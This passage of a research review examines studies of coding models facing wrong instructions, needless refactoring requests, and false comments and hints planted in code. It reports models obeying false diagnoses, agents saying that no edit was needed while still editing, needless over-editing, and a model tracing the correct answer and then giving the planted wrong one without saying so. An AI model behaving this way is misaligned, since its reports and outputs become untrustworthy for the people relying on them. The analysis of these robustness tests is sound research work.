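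$$\frac{r}{r + d}$$

whatever the share at the start. For Gemini's small edits on programs that began correct, that is 6.2 / 35.5, or about 17%. In practice, many runs settle on one version or repeat a cycle, so the formula only indicates the direction.

Some of the cycles closely resemble p03739. In one, Gemini changed the length of a piece of text from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next pass, and explained both changes confidently. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and a faulty one. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that small edits force a model to work within someone else's version of the solution, while a full rewrite lets it use the version it would tend to write itself.

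The study didn't vary reasoning effort. In the small-edit format, the model wrote a few sentences of reasoning before its edit, so the study also tested asking for the same reasoning before a whole-file rewrite. It concluded that the edit format, not the reasoning, caused the longer runs and the cycling. That comparison covered how the runs ended but not how many programs the model fixed.

The two models were small, well behind current ones, and had no specification to check the code against. Jaiswal and colleagues gave their models a specification and a failing test, asked for complete programs, and stopped each loop once every test passed, so the models never revised a program that already passed. The damage rates therefore don't apply to their experiment, but they show that a wrong instruction may not have caused the faults that appear after it. To measure ghost errors properly, the researchers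 would need to give the same model the same code without the instruction and count the new faults.

Making a model less willing to edit can also stop it from repairing faulty code. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern in Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity associated with judging code to be buggy. When they suppressed it, the model stopped editing, which left all the correct programs intact but none of the faulty ones fixed.

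### What "irrecoverable" counts

The irrecoverable damage rate is the share of problems that a model can't recover in the recovery loop. Jaiswal and colleagues say this is most problems, but their paper has two standards for recovery. In the main text, damage is irrecoverable if the model can't produce a program that passes more tests than the original buggy one. In the appendix, the scoring procedure counts a recovery only if every test passes.

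The two definitions can classify the same result in opposite ways. Suppose a program originally passed 60 of 100 tests, wrong instructions reduced that to 10, and self-guided repair raised it to 95. The text's definition counts this as recovery, but the procedure's counts it as irrecoverable damage. The procedure's stricter definition requires the model to undo the damage and also fix the original bug, which it may never have been able to do. A model that restored the reviewer's version of `second_largest` to its exact original state would therefore fail, even though it had reversed all of the damage.

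Problem p03863 met the conditions for the recovery loop, with 90 of 103 tests passing. The original program must have passed at least 26 tests for the problem to enter the misdirected loop, but the paper doesn't give the exact number. If the original passed fewer than 90, the code was already better than the original before recovery began, but it would still count as irrecoverable unless the model got the other 13 tests to pass.

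This could explain some of the differences between models. Qwen3-Coder had the most irrecoverable problems and GPT-5.3 Codex the fewest, which the researchers link to how much each model resists wrong instructions. But Qwen3-Coder had failed 107 of the original 538 problems under both the correct and the wrong diagnosis, more than twice as many as any other model, while GPT-5.3 Codex had failed 11. A model that can't fix a program even with a correct diagnosis is unlikely to fix it later from worse code, so these failures may have nothing to do with the wrong instructions.

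Jaiswal and colleagues say that the baseline and recovery loops differ only in their starting code, but the loops also use different problems. A problem enters the baseline loop if the model fails it once. It enters the recovery loop only if the model fails it on the first attempt and then, in most cases, in five more passes. This selects for harder problems, so the recovery loop would probably have a lower success rate even if the damage did no lasting harm. A fairer comparison would take every problem in the recovery loop and also run five self-guided passes from its original buggy code. The gap between the two success rates would then be due to the damage.

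Some of the damaged programs contain no code. On p03666, Qwen3-Coder's last reply in the misdirected loop hit the token cap before producing any code, so recovery began with an empty file. The model then wrote a program that passed 100 of 134 tests, and all of them by pass 3. The researchers present this as an escape from a corrupted state, although the model had no corrupted code to repair.

Starting from an empty file may even be easier than repairing damaged code. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately scrambled JavaScript that contained misleading names and asked it to reconstruct readable code. When told to check each name against the mathematics, the model still kept false names in all 12 trials. Telling it to write the program from scratch cut their survival from 100% to 20% in a physics program and to zero in a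 pathfinding program. Misleading names aren't the same as faulty logic, and these results come from one model on two programs. Still, they fit with Olausson and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 did slightly worse with many repairs of a few poor programs than with fresh attempts.

Models also often rewrite programs without being asked. Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2026) report in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* that leading models asked to debug a program often regenerate a correct solution with far more changes than the bug needs. On p02788 in the baseline loop, Qwen3-Coder spent two passes patching an elaborate data structure, then replaced it with a simple queue that passed all 93 tests. Such a rewrite removes damage without the model having to identify it. This is a good way to recover on a contest program, but it would be much riskier in a large codebase where other code depends on the parts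 removed.

### The comparison of effort levels

All of these loops used the same low or zero reasoning effort as the single attempts. To test whether that explained the failures, Jaiswal and colleagues reran qualifying models at zero, low and medium effort on a stratified subset of 100 problems, which keeps chosen types of problem in set proportions. They don't explain which models qualified or what the types were, and they didn't test high effort.

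The researchers report that more reasoning didn't improve the repairs. Most models got worse because they used up their token allowance on reasoning before they wrote any code. GPT-5.3 Codex kept producing code at every reasoning level but didn't do meaningfully better than with no reasoning. They conclude that the limit on recovery doesn't depend on how much a model reasons.

A more basic problem than the comparison's size is that the models had no wrong instruction to obey or resist. Its stated purpose was to check whether blind obedience comes from the models' architecture and not from their reasoning settings, but the paper describes it as a comparison under the self-guided condition, where the model gets no diagnosis. It therefore tests whether reasoning helps a model fix an ordinary bug unaided. Reasoning could fail to help with that and still make a model much better at rejecting a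 reviewer's false claim, because checking a claim about one line is often easier than finding a bug.

The evidence on repairing damaged code is hard to interpret. According to a chart caption, recovery levels off within two passes at every reasoning setting, including elevated ones. But the paper's description of its setup includes no recovery runs at elevated effort, and the published settings for the recovery loop list only low effort and none. Running the loop at medium effort would be the most direct test of the paper's claim, but if the researchers did this, they would need to report which models and problems they used and how many replies hit the cap.

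They also decided in advance to treat the failure as architectural if accuracy stayed the same across effort levels. For most models accuracy fell instead, which they attribute to the token cap they had chosen.

### Running out of room

Reasoning counted towards the 5,000-token cap, and a truncated reply with no usable code meant something different in each experiment:

| Experiment | How a truncated reply without code counts |
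|---|---|
| Single attempt | Every test fails |
| Baseline loop | No recovery |
| Misdirected loop | Continued obedience |
| Recovery loop | Irrecoverable damage |

The third row is the oddest. A model that spends 5,000 tokens working out why the instruction is wrong, and never reaches the code, has not carried out the instruction, but the procedure still records it as obedient and passes an empty file to the recovery loop. If these loops were run at higher effort under the same cap, longer reasoning would tend to raise the recorded rates of obedience and irrecoverable damage, whatever the reasoning contained.

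The cap affects some runs even without extended reasoning. On p02569, Qwen3-Coder stayed at 23 of 84 tests passing for four recovery passes, then hit the cap and returned an empty reply. On p02919, it hit the cap in pass 4. Under the stated procedure, the loop should stop there, but the printed run continues from an empty file and ends with a new program that fails all 17 tests. Both runs count as irrecoverable.

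Truncation can make it impossible to tell whether reasoning helped, harmed or made no difference. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems with no reasoning. At medium effort it solves 45, gets 15 wrong and reaches the output limit before finishing the other 40. Its score has dropped from 60% to 45%, but with a higher limit it might have solved anywhere from none to all of the 40 truncated problems, for a total between 45% and 85%.

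Counting only completed replies would probably make reasoning look better than it is. The model in the example is right on 45 of the 60 problems it finishes, or 75%, but it probably finishes the easier ones and hits the cap on the harder ones. The scripts record whether each reply hit the cap, so the researchers could at least report how many did at each level. A better experiment would raise the cap until few replies are cut off, then compare the levels on the same problems.

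The result is still useful to developers who cap replies at about 5,000 tokens. They should expect most of these models to return less code when reasoning effort goes up, so they have reason to change the cap and the effort setting together. But the result isn't evidence that more reasoning fails to improve repairs when the model finishes its answer.

The researchers' broader explanation doesn't fit p03863 or p03739. They say that fixing buggy code is pattern recognition governed by fixed syntactic rules, so more thinking can't help. That may be true of a misspelt method name. But in p03863 the program runs without errors and the model has to work out who wins a game, and in p03739 the clue is that a count of steps has come out negative.

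### How much GPT-5.3 Codex can tell us

The truncation objection doesn't apply to GPT-5.3 Codex, because it kept producing code as effort rose. Its flat result is the best evidence in the paper that extra reasoning doesn't help. That result makes a very large gain from medium effort unlikely for this model on short contest programs when nobody has misled it.

With only 100 problems, most of which the model already solves without reasoning, McNemar's test could easily miss a moderate gain. Suppose the model solves 85 without reasoning, which is about as high as its unaided rate could be, given its results under wrong diagnoses. If medium effort solves six of the 15 failures (40%) but breaks two programs that used to work, the score rises to 89. McNemar's statistic is then $(6 - 2)^2 / 8$, or 2.0, well below the 3.84 threshold.

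GPT-5.3 Codex also had the least to reverse, with the fewest problems in the misdirected loop and the fewest irrecoverable ones at the end. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 failed far more often under wrong diagnoses, so they had more room to improve, but the token cap makes it hard to tell how reasoning would affect any model that stopped producing code.

No independent replication seems to have appeared yet. The paper says that all its code, prompts and data are in the appendix, but the appendix contains only a table of pass and fail counts for the single attempts, outlines of the scripts, and selected example runs, which all come from Qwen3-Coder. The researchers could run a direct test fairly cheaply with the materials they already have. They would give each model the 538 wrong diagnoses again at every effort level, with enough tokens to finish, and record separately whether the code followed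 the instruction and whether it passed. They could then put the programs damaged in this test through self-guided repair at each level, alongside the original versions.

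## Agents told to keep refactoring code that is already clean

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, for instance by splitting a long function in two. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked coding agents to refactor the same programs. They also included two effort levels that Jaiswal and colleagues left out, high and a level above it.

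The code in this study has no bug, and the request to refactor it is unnecessary rather than false. An agent that obeys can still end up with a working program. Such a request is harder to refute than a wrong diagnosis. A model could prove the reviewer wrong by tracing `second_largest` on 1, 2, 3, but no example proves that a program needs no more refactoring. The agent has to judge that the code is good enough and leave it alone while the user keeps asking for changes.

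### Ten requests with no target

Jiang and colleagues tested coding agents on 60 Java codebases. Fifty are textbook algorithms, each in a single file of 13 to 229 lines, with solutions from the tutorial site GeeksforGeeks. The other ten are student projects of 1,395 to 2,065 lines that received high grades. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. All five models ran at high reasoning effort.

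A language model played the developer. It was allowed to ask for more refactoring but not to say what to change, where, why or how. Each run lasted ten turns in a single session, so the agent, unlike the models in the July 2026 repair loops, could look back at its earlier edits and explanations.

Of the 3,000 turns, 454 (about 15%) ended without an edit. Jiang and colleagues expected a good agent to decline on the first turn, or to make one cleanup pass and decline on the second. No model did this on average. On the algorithm programs, Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged at turn 3.24 on average, and Sonnet 4.6 at about turn 5. The three GPT models averaged close to turn 10, the value the researchers also assigned to runs that never stopped editing.

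The study's quality measurements cast doubt on whether the code was already clean. Complexity, technical debt and "code smells" (patterns that often signal poor design) all dropped sharply after the first turn and then levelled off, while coupling, the degree to which classes depend on one another, kept rising. By these measures, most of the edits after the first weren't worth making. The evidence of needless editing therefore comes from turns 2 to 10, but the totals for how much code the agents changed also include the first turn.

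### How much the agents changed

For each turn, the researchers add up the lines the agent added, deleted and edited in place, and divide by the length of the original program:

$$\text{churn}_t = \frac{a_t + d_t + e_t}{l_0}$$

They total this separately for the turns before the agent first leaves the code unchanged and for the turns after. Suppose an agent starts with a 20-line program and behaves like this:

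| Turn | What the agent does | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves a calculation into a new helper function | 10 |
| 2 | Nothing | 0 |
| 3 | Deletes the helper and puts the calculation back | 10 |
| 4 | Creates the helper again | 10 |

Its churn is 0.5 before the first stop and 1.0 after it. On the algorithm programs, the averages for four of the models were as follows, with the totals added here:

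| Model | Churn before first stop | Churn after first stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.22 | 1.44 | 9.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.41 | 6.69 | 16.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.52 | 0.40 | 9.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.97 | 0 | 30.97 |

GPT-5.4-mini reached 20.52 before its first stop. GPT-5.4 has no churn after stopping because it never stopped before the last turn.

Opus 4.8 stopped earliest and then edited more than any other model, partly because it had more turns left. Dividing the averages gives a rough rate of 4.2 times the original program per turn before its first stop and 1.0 times afterwards. Despite slowing down, it still edited more in total than GPT-5.5, which hardly ever stopped.

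The setup also made it difficult for an agent to keep declining to edit. In 275 of the 454 turns without an edit, the agent asked the developer for a concrete goal. That is a sensible reply to a vague request, but the rules allowed the simulated developer only to ask for more refactoring. An agent that received the same request again instead of an answer might reasonably have guessed at what the user wanted. Jiang and colleagues describe their developer as a worst case, modelled on people who direct an agent without reading the code closely.

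The top figure in the abstract, rewriting up to 31 times the original codebase, makes the editing sound more extreme than it may have been. The programs were tiny, and churn is divided by the original line count even after a program grows. If a 20-line program has grown to 100 lines, replacing every line once adds at least 5 to the total. On the student projects, churn before the first stop ranged from 0.47 for Opus 4.8 to 0.88 for GPT-5.4. A churn of 0.88 on a 1,700-line project is about 1,500 lines, roughly the same as 30.97 on a 50-line program.

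### Large edits and needless edits

The number of changed lines is also a poor guide to how many were unnecessary. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful patches that 18 models had written for real software tasks. They undid each block of changes separately and reran the tests to see whether the patch still worked. On one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and another 13% were documentation. Only about 11% of the blocks of program code were unnecessary by this standard, slightly less than in the developers' own patches. Under a stricter check that also compared how the programs behaved, the agents did worse than the developers.

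This method wouldn't work on refactoring, because undoing a refactoring should never make a test fail. Jiang and colleagues instead rely on the starting code being good and on the quality scores levelling off. This is reasonable for the later turns, but their line counts don't distinguish a rewritten method from a new comment. They also didn't check whether the programs still worked after ten turns, so the study doesn't show how often the extra editing broke them.

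Some of the extra editing may come from poor judgement about what to refactor rather than eagerness to obey. In *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues found that agents carry out well-specified refactorings competently but have trouble choosing the ones that human developers chose. When given only a general area to work on, GPT-5.2 scored 7.9% for agreement with the human choices. Adding a separate planning stage before the edits raised this to 15.1%, so thinking first helped, but agreement was still low.

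Jiang and colleagues also varied the request and the size of the codebase. When the developer sent only the word "refactor", the agents were often unsure what the user wanted, and some recognised that they were in a test. When a simulated expert gave concrete directions, the agents produced more churn before they first stopped. That is hard to count against them, since their job was to follow those directions. On large open-source projects (Jiang and colleagues say four but name five), the agents again kept editing. Their changes were smaller relative to the codebase but could run to thousands of lines in one turn.

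### Five levels of effort on one program

To compare levels of reasoning effort, Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on a single Java program, a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. They kept the simulated developer and the ten turns, and made ten runs at each of five effort levels: none, low, medium, high and xhigh. The agent made substantial edits at every level rather than stopping. At higher levels, it more often removed code it had added and restored code it had deleted. The researchers conclude that too little reasoning doesn't fully explain the behavior.

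The paper reports this result in one sentence, without giving the size of the increase, whether it was steady from one level to the next, or how much the ten runs at each level varied. The figures for each level are in a supplement. The counts were probably small, since GPT-5.5 at high effort removed an average of 1.5 of its own additions per algorithm program in the main experiment, the fewest of the five models, compared with 13 for GPT-5.4.

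Ten runs at each effort level show how much the agent varies on binary search, but all fifty runs used that one program, so they can't show how the effect varies between programs. The comparison can support the claim that raising the effort setting doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop, but not that more reasoning generally makes an agent less stable. Binary search is also short and has several familiar variants, so an agent that reasons for longer may just have more alternatives to switch between. A student project with 20 classes might give a different result.

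The two measures that rose with effort, rollback and reimplementation, are also ambiguous as evidence of self-correction. Rollback counts the classes and methods that the agent created and later removed. Reimplementation counts the classes and methods that were removed and later added back, whether they came from the agent or from the original program. In the 20-line example, deleting the helper in turn 3 counts as one rollback, and creating it again in turn 4 counts as one reimplementation.

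But deleting a needless helper also reverses a needless edit. An agent that adds five helpers and keeps them scores zero for rollback, while one that adds five and then deletes them because the program was simpler without them scores five. Restoring an original method after deleting it by mistake raises the reimplementation score in the same way. So more rollback at higher effort could mean that the agent was going back and forth, or that reasoning helped it identify its own bad additions. Comparing the final program with the original could help tell these apart by showing whether higher effort left it closer or further away.

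Another weakness of the rollback formula is that it identifies a method by its name and signature (the inputs it takes), so renaming a helper that the agent had added counts as removing it. If higher effort leads to more renaming, the score goes up even though the agent has removed nothing.

### A wider test of reasoning and edit size

A larger comparison, on a different task, had mixed results. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small faults in each of 400 working Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair for each. They then measured how much more of the function a model changed than it had to. A score of 0.30 means roughly that the excess changes amount to 30% of the function.

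They ran many models with and without reasoning, first with a plain request to fix the function and then with an added clause asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. These are the average scores for six models, counting only repairs that passed the tests:

| Model | No reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning and the added clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.159 |
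| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.395 | 0.226 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.275 | 0.265 | 0.218 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.115 | 0.097 | 0.048 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.101 | 0.094 | 0.059 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.059 |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5's edits stayed the same size but added somewhat more branching and nesting (a complexity score of 1.02, against 0.79 without reasoning). GPT-5.4 changed more code with reasoning, and Grok 4.3 changed less. For every model in the table, the added clause shrank the edits more than reasoning did. This suggests that models often edit too much because of how they interpret the request, which longer reasoning won't necessarily change. The plain request asked the model to "fix and complete" the function, and the word "complete" could also have encouraged additions.

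The same experiment is relevant to the token cap that cut replies short in the July 2026 study. Zhu, Lim and Kan gave the Claude models up to 64,000 tokens and used the providers' own limits for the others. Under these limits, three models from the July study solved more problems with reasoning than without: Kimi K2.5 rose from 77.0% to 83.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 87.8% to 89.8%, and GLM-5 from 84.0% to 85.9%. The last two gains are about eight problems each and could be due to chance. As in the July study's effort comparison, nobody had misled the models about where the fault was.

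### Declining in words and editing anyway

Jiang and colleagues also measured how often an agent edits the code in a turn where it indicates that no edit is needed. On the algorithm programs, this happened in 36.0% of such turns for Sonnet 4.6, 24.3% for Opus 4.8, 16.0% for GPT-5.4, and 4.0% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. On the student projects, the figure for Opus 4.8 was 71.7%, more than twice that of any other model.

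Agents may notice that an instruction is wrong and follow it anyway. If these figures are sound, they are better evidence of this than the July 2026 study's separate CORRECT or INCORRECT probe, because the agent makes the judgement and the edit in the same turn.

The weak point is how the researchers identified the judgements. Two of them read the turns without an edit and sorted the agents' responses into three kinds: refusing to act, claiming the code was already as good as it should be, and asking for a concrete goal. They then built a keyword detector to find similar wording in the agent's reasoning and replies across all 3,000 turns. The detector flagged 430 of the 454 turns without an edit. Its precision was 72.0%, meaning that 72.0% of the turns it flagged had no edit. That implies it flagged about 597 turns, of which about 167 did contain an edit.

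Jiang and colleagues count the same 167 turns as false positives when they assess the detector and as contradictions when they measure the contradiction rate. The contradiction rate across all turns is therefore one minus the detector's precision, or 28%. An early version of the keyword list had a precision of 34.0%, which would have given a contradiction rate of 66%. The researchers lowered the rate by deleting generic phrases from the list, without any change in the agents' behavior.

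Telling a real contradiction from a false positive requires reading the flagged turns, and the paper doesn't report that anyone did. The hand coding covered the turns without an edit, which by definition can't contain a contradiction. Many of the flagged turns with an edit could be consistent. For example, an agent might write that it has removed a duplicated check and that no further refactoring is needed. It might also make an edit and then ask whether the user has a particular goal in mind. The detector seems to count that question as a claim that no edit is needed, because the 24 turns without an edit that it missed match the 24 that the paper says showed none of the three kinds of wording.

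The model's developer may have intended some of the real contradictions. An agent might reply that the code is already in good shape, then make one more small improvement because the user has asked again. This is roughly what Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to do when it disagrees with a coding request. If these contradictions are intended, that would help explain why the two Claude models have the highest rates on the algorithm programs.

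The 71.7% for Opus 4.8 needs particular care. The paper's chart shows each run's result and then their average, so the figure appears to be an average of ten percentages, one for each student project. A run with one flagged turn would then count as much as a run with eight. These projects are also large enough for an agent to say truthfully that most of the code is fine and still find something to change. A person could read all 167 turns in about a day and find out how much of the effect is real.

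Asking agents directly about their edits avoids the keyword problem. Goel and colleagues had 17 models review their own finished patches, justify each change and drop any they couldn't justify. About 66% of the code changes they dropped were unnecessary by the stricter check, so the models were fairly selective. But they found only about 36% of the unnecessary code, and in 1.8% of cases they broke a patch that had worked.

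## False comments and hints inside the code

In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) put false statements inside working programs. The model only has to predict what the program returns, not change the code. It can refute most of the false statements by tracing the code on one input, whereas in the refactoring study no example could prove to an agent that its instruction was wrong.

The benchmark has 1,279 Python questions. 800 come from CRUXEval, a set of short functions written by a language model, and 479 come from LiveCodeBench, which draws on 85 solutions that people submitted to the practice site LeetCode. For each question, the model gets a function and an input and must give the exact output. The researchers ran every altered program to check that it still worked, so the right answer is always the code's actual output.

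### What the researchers added

One LiveCodeBench function, `minimumCost`, adds a cost for each place where two neighbouring characters in a string differ. For the string "0011" it returns 2. All but one of these examples come from that function:

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| New names | `minimumCost` becomes `f`, and `s` becomes `Var_1` |
| Convoluted conditions | `s[i - 1] != s[i]` becomes `(lambda: s[i - 1] != s[i])()` |
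| Dead code | A loop that starts with `while False`, so it never runs |
| False comments | "This step is redundant and can be ignored during execution", beside the line that adds the cost |
| False print statements | "Loop execution is skipped in most practical scenarios", before a loop that runs seven times (from another function) |
| False hint | "The return value is 3", beside the `return` line |

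Lam and colleagues also combined the first three alterations, which make the code messier without making any claim about it.

GPT-4o wrote the false text. For the comments and print statements, it produced generic messages, and the researchers picked the ones that contradicted ordinary code. For each hint, it changed the correct output to a plausible wrong one. A hint is therefore a single precise claim about the answer, while the comments and print statements are vaguer and appear throughout the function. Some are too vague to be strictly false. For example, a message that a loop is skipped "in most practical scenarios" could be true even if the loop runs this time.

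### Answering at once or step by step

Lam and colleagues tested 17 models that don't reason unless asked to: two versions of GPT-4o, two of Claude 3.5, three Gemini models, DeepSeek-V3, four Llama models and five Qwen2.5 models. For a direct answer, the model could write nothing but its prediction. For a step-by-step answer, it had to execute the program in writing first. The paper's figures imply these average accuracies:

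| Condition | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean code | 57.4% | 77.6% |
| Messy code (first three alterations combined) | 43.4% | 66.9% |
| False comments | 44.0% | 66.5% |
| False print statements | 44.2% | 63.0% |
| False hint | 46.3% | 73.0% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in every condition. Models that reasoned through code full of false statements were more accurate than models that answered directly about clean code. But false statements still lowered accuracy. With reasoning, the loss caused by a false hint fell from 11.1 percentage points to 4.6, while the loss caused by false print statements rose slightly, from 13.3 points to 14.6.

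Lam and colleagues measure each loss as a share of the model's accuracy on clean code. That accuracy is higher with reasoning, so this measure makes reasoning look more protective. The loss from print statements falls from 23.6% without reasoning to 19.6% with it, and the average loss over all conditions, with extra weight on messy code, falls from 23.2% to 13.7%. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the final conference version of the paper, gives the averages as 23.2% and 13.8%.

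Print statements probably do more harm in step-by-step answers because the program executes them. A model that works through the program line by line copies each printed message into its reasoning and may then treat it as a fact about the code. Qwen2.5-72B did this on a function that counts the characters in a string. It copied the false message that the function returns an empty list, correctly counted all seven characters, and still answered with an empty list.

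The averages also combine very different results for individual models. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's relative loss from print statements fell from 19.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose from 32.3% to 42.2%. In general, reasoning protected larger models more.

The researchers also told three models to ignore comments and anything else that wasn't code when answering the LiveCodeBench questions. This instruction made almost no difference to direct answers. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy with false comments rose from 39.7% to 41.8%. When it reasoned step by step, the instruction raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 82.1%, still well below its 92.1% on clean code. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B gained less than two points each. A warning about unreliable text may therefore need some reasoning to have an effect, and even then may not be enough.

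### Correct steps, wrong answer

One published trace, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, involves a function that finds the length of the longest stretch of a list in which the numbers go up by 1, down by 1, up by 1 and so on. For the list 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, the answer is 4, because the last four numbers fit the pattern. The false hint gave the return value as 3.

Claude began with the first number and correctly stopped when the list went up twice in a row. It then started from the second number:

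| Move | Change | Length of the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | +1 | 2 |
| 4 to 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 to 4 | +1 | 4 |

Claude recorded the longest length as 4 and correctly noted that no later starting point would give a longer stretch. It then gave the final value as 3, both in the next line and in its answer. When Lam and colleagues removed the hint, Claude went through the same computations and answered 4.

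Claude never mentions the hint in the trace, so a reader would see that the last two steps contradict each other but not where the 3 came from. The omission also makes it hard to tell whether Claude noticed the conflict. A single trace could be a slip, but when Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned step by step on the LiveCodeBench questions, it scored 9.6 points lower with false hints than without them.

A model repairing code could likewise trace the program correctly and still write the reviewer's fix. To avoid that, it would need to check the fix against its own trace before answering.

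### Models trained to reason

Lam and colleagues also tested three reasoning models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They ran o3-mini at low and high effort, which makes it possible to compare effort levels in the same model. On the LiveCodeBench questions, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy on clean code | Messy code | False comments | False print statements | False hint |
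|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | −0.6 | −12.3 | −3.6 | −19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | −0.2 | −5.6 | −0.6 | −28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | −1.3 | −2.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.9 | −1.0 |

Messy code and the print statements had little effect on any of the three models. Comments did more damage, which Lam and colleagues attribute to the models treating comments as authoritative. Higher reasoning effort raised o3-mini's accuracy with false comments from 86.6% to 94.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is about 37 questions, and no reply in either condition reached the 20,000-token limit.

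False hints barely affected DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B but badly affected o3-mini, more so at high effort. The paper concludes that these three models were more robust under all the alterations, but this is wrong for o3-mini. The 17 other models lost only 5.5 points on average from the same hints when they reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o lost nothing.

Lam and colleagues conclude that extra effort made o3-mini's problem worse. This is less certain because at least one high-effort reply to a false hint reached the 20,000-token limit. These replies averaged 3,767 tokens, so no more than 19% could have reached the limit. Truncation therefore can't explain the whole 28-point loss, and o3-mini must have completed many answers and got them wrong. But truncation could explain the whole difference between low and high effort, and counting the truncated replies would show whether it does.

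It would also help to know how many of o3-mini's wrong answers matched the hint. The paper prints no reasoning from o3-mini, so we can't tell whether the model relied on the hint or computed the right value and then gave the hinted one because it inferred that the user wanted it.

Lam and colleagues left out several models that were already available, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7, because of their cost, but planned to add more models to a public leaderboard. Their paper predates all five models in the July 2026 repair study. The three reasoning models responded so differently in 2025 that o3-mini's weakness may not carry over to later OpenAI models.

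### Reasoning that doesn't settle

False hints made every reasoning model write more. These are the average numbers of reasoning tokens on the LiveCodeBench questions:

| Model | Clean code | Messy code | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 240 | 543 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1,084 | 2,632 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 906 | 1,618 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 1,518 | 2,488 | 3,713 |

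Messy code also lengthened the reasoning, so the increase isn't only a response to contradiction. But at high effort, o3-mini wrote about three and a half times as much with a false hint as with clean code. If wrong instructions have a similar effect in code repair, they make a model more likely to reach a tight token cap before it finishes.

In four of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions with false hints, QwQ-32B reasoned for more than 32,000 tokens without settling on an answer. Lam and colleagues divided one of these runs into six stages. In that run, the function looks for three numbers in a list where the middle one is the largest, and returns the smallest possible sum, or −1 if there are none. For the list 6, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5, the correct answer is −1, but the hint gave 12.

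QwQ-32B calculated −1 and got the same result when it checked. After it reached the hint in its reasoning, it repeated the calculation several times and kept getting −1, but expressed less confidence in the result each time. It began to search for combinations that add up to 12, the false answer in the hint, which looked more plausible because the list contained 3, 4 and 5. Finally it wrote that it was confused and repeated "Hmm" for more than 12,000 tokens until the run was stopped. The running total of words such as "wait" and "perhaps" grew roughly with the square of the length of the reasoning.

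In their conference slides, Lam, Wang and colleagues explain this as the model trying to justify the hint while sticking to a calculation that contradicts it. That explanation fits this run, in which the model had the right answer from the start. It noticed the conflict but had no rule for deciding whether to believe the hint or its own calculation. More reasoning couldn't resolve the conflict, because each new check gave the same evidence as the last.

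These failures were rare, at 0.8% of the LiveCodeBench questions with false hints, and they came from one fairly small model, QwQ-32B. It answered only about five fewer questions correctly with false hints than with clean code, so the four runaway cases could account for most of its loss. On nearly all the other questions, it checked for longer and got the right answer.

### From prediction to repair

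These results support the simplest argument for reasoning, which is that it lets a model check a claim against the code. Most of the models did this much better when they wrote out the steps. But several features of the task make false claims easier to reject than in code repair.

The question supplies the input to trace, so the model can't choose an example that happens to support the false claim, as it could with `second_largest`.

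The code in the benchmark is also always right, so the model should believe it whenever a comment disagrees about the output. In repair, the code is known to be faulty, and a comment that contradicts it may describe what the programmer intended. The benchmark has no condition with true comments or hints, so a model that ignored all comments and hints would score no worse.

Lam and colleagues also tested a task somewhat closer to debugging, in which the model must find an input that produces a given output. False hints about the input lowered accuracy by 20.0% on average when models answered directly and by 11.6% when they reasoned step by step. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model specialised for code, reasoning only reduced the loss from 36.5% to 33.4%. False comments did no harm on average and sometimes helped. On one question, GPT-4o accepted false comments that most of the operations had no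 effect, chose an input that avoided those operations, and got the right answer. As in the repair study, a correct result doesn't show that the model rejected the false claim.

The largest difference is that a reviewer's request tells the model to do something, while a comment only gives it information. Nobody asks the model to make the comment true, so a model that has noticed the error has little reason to go along with it. The models in the benchmark also never write a patch, so the results provide no evidence on whether reasoning helps to reverse one. A closer test of resisting a wrong instruction would use the same false sentence twice, once as a comment in a faulty program and once as a reviewer's instruction to change that program. If reasoning protected the model only from the comment, the remaining errors would come from obeying the reviewer rather than from failing to check the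 claim.

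## Errors planted in the model's own reasoning

A false comment is part of the program, so a model can treat it as someone else's claim. Researchers have also planted errors in the model's own reasoning, where the errors look like steps it has already taken. A model that has accepted a wrong instruction is in a similar position, because its later reasoning builds on the mistake. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared how well models notice such errors with how well they recover from them.

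### Four kinds of planted thought

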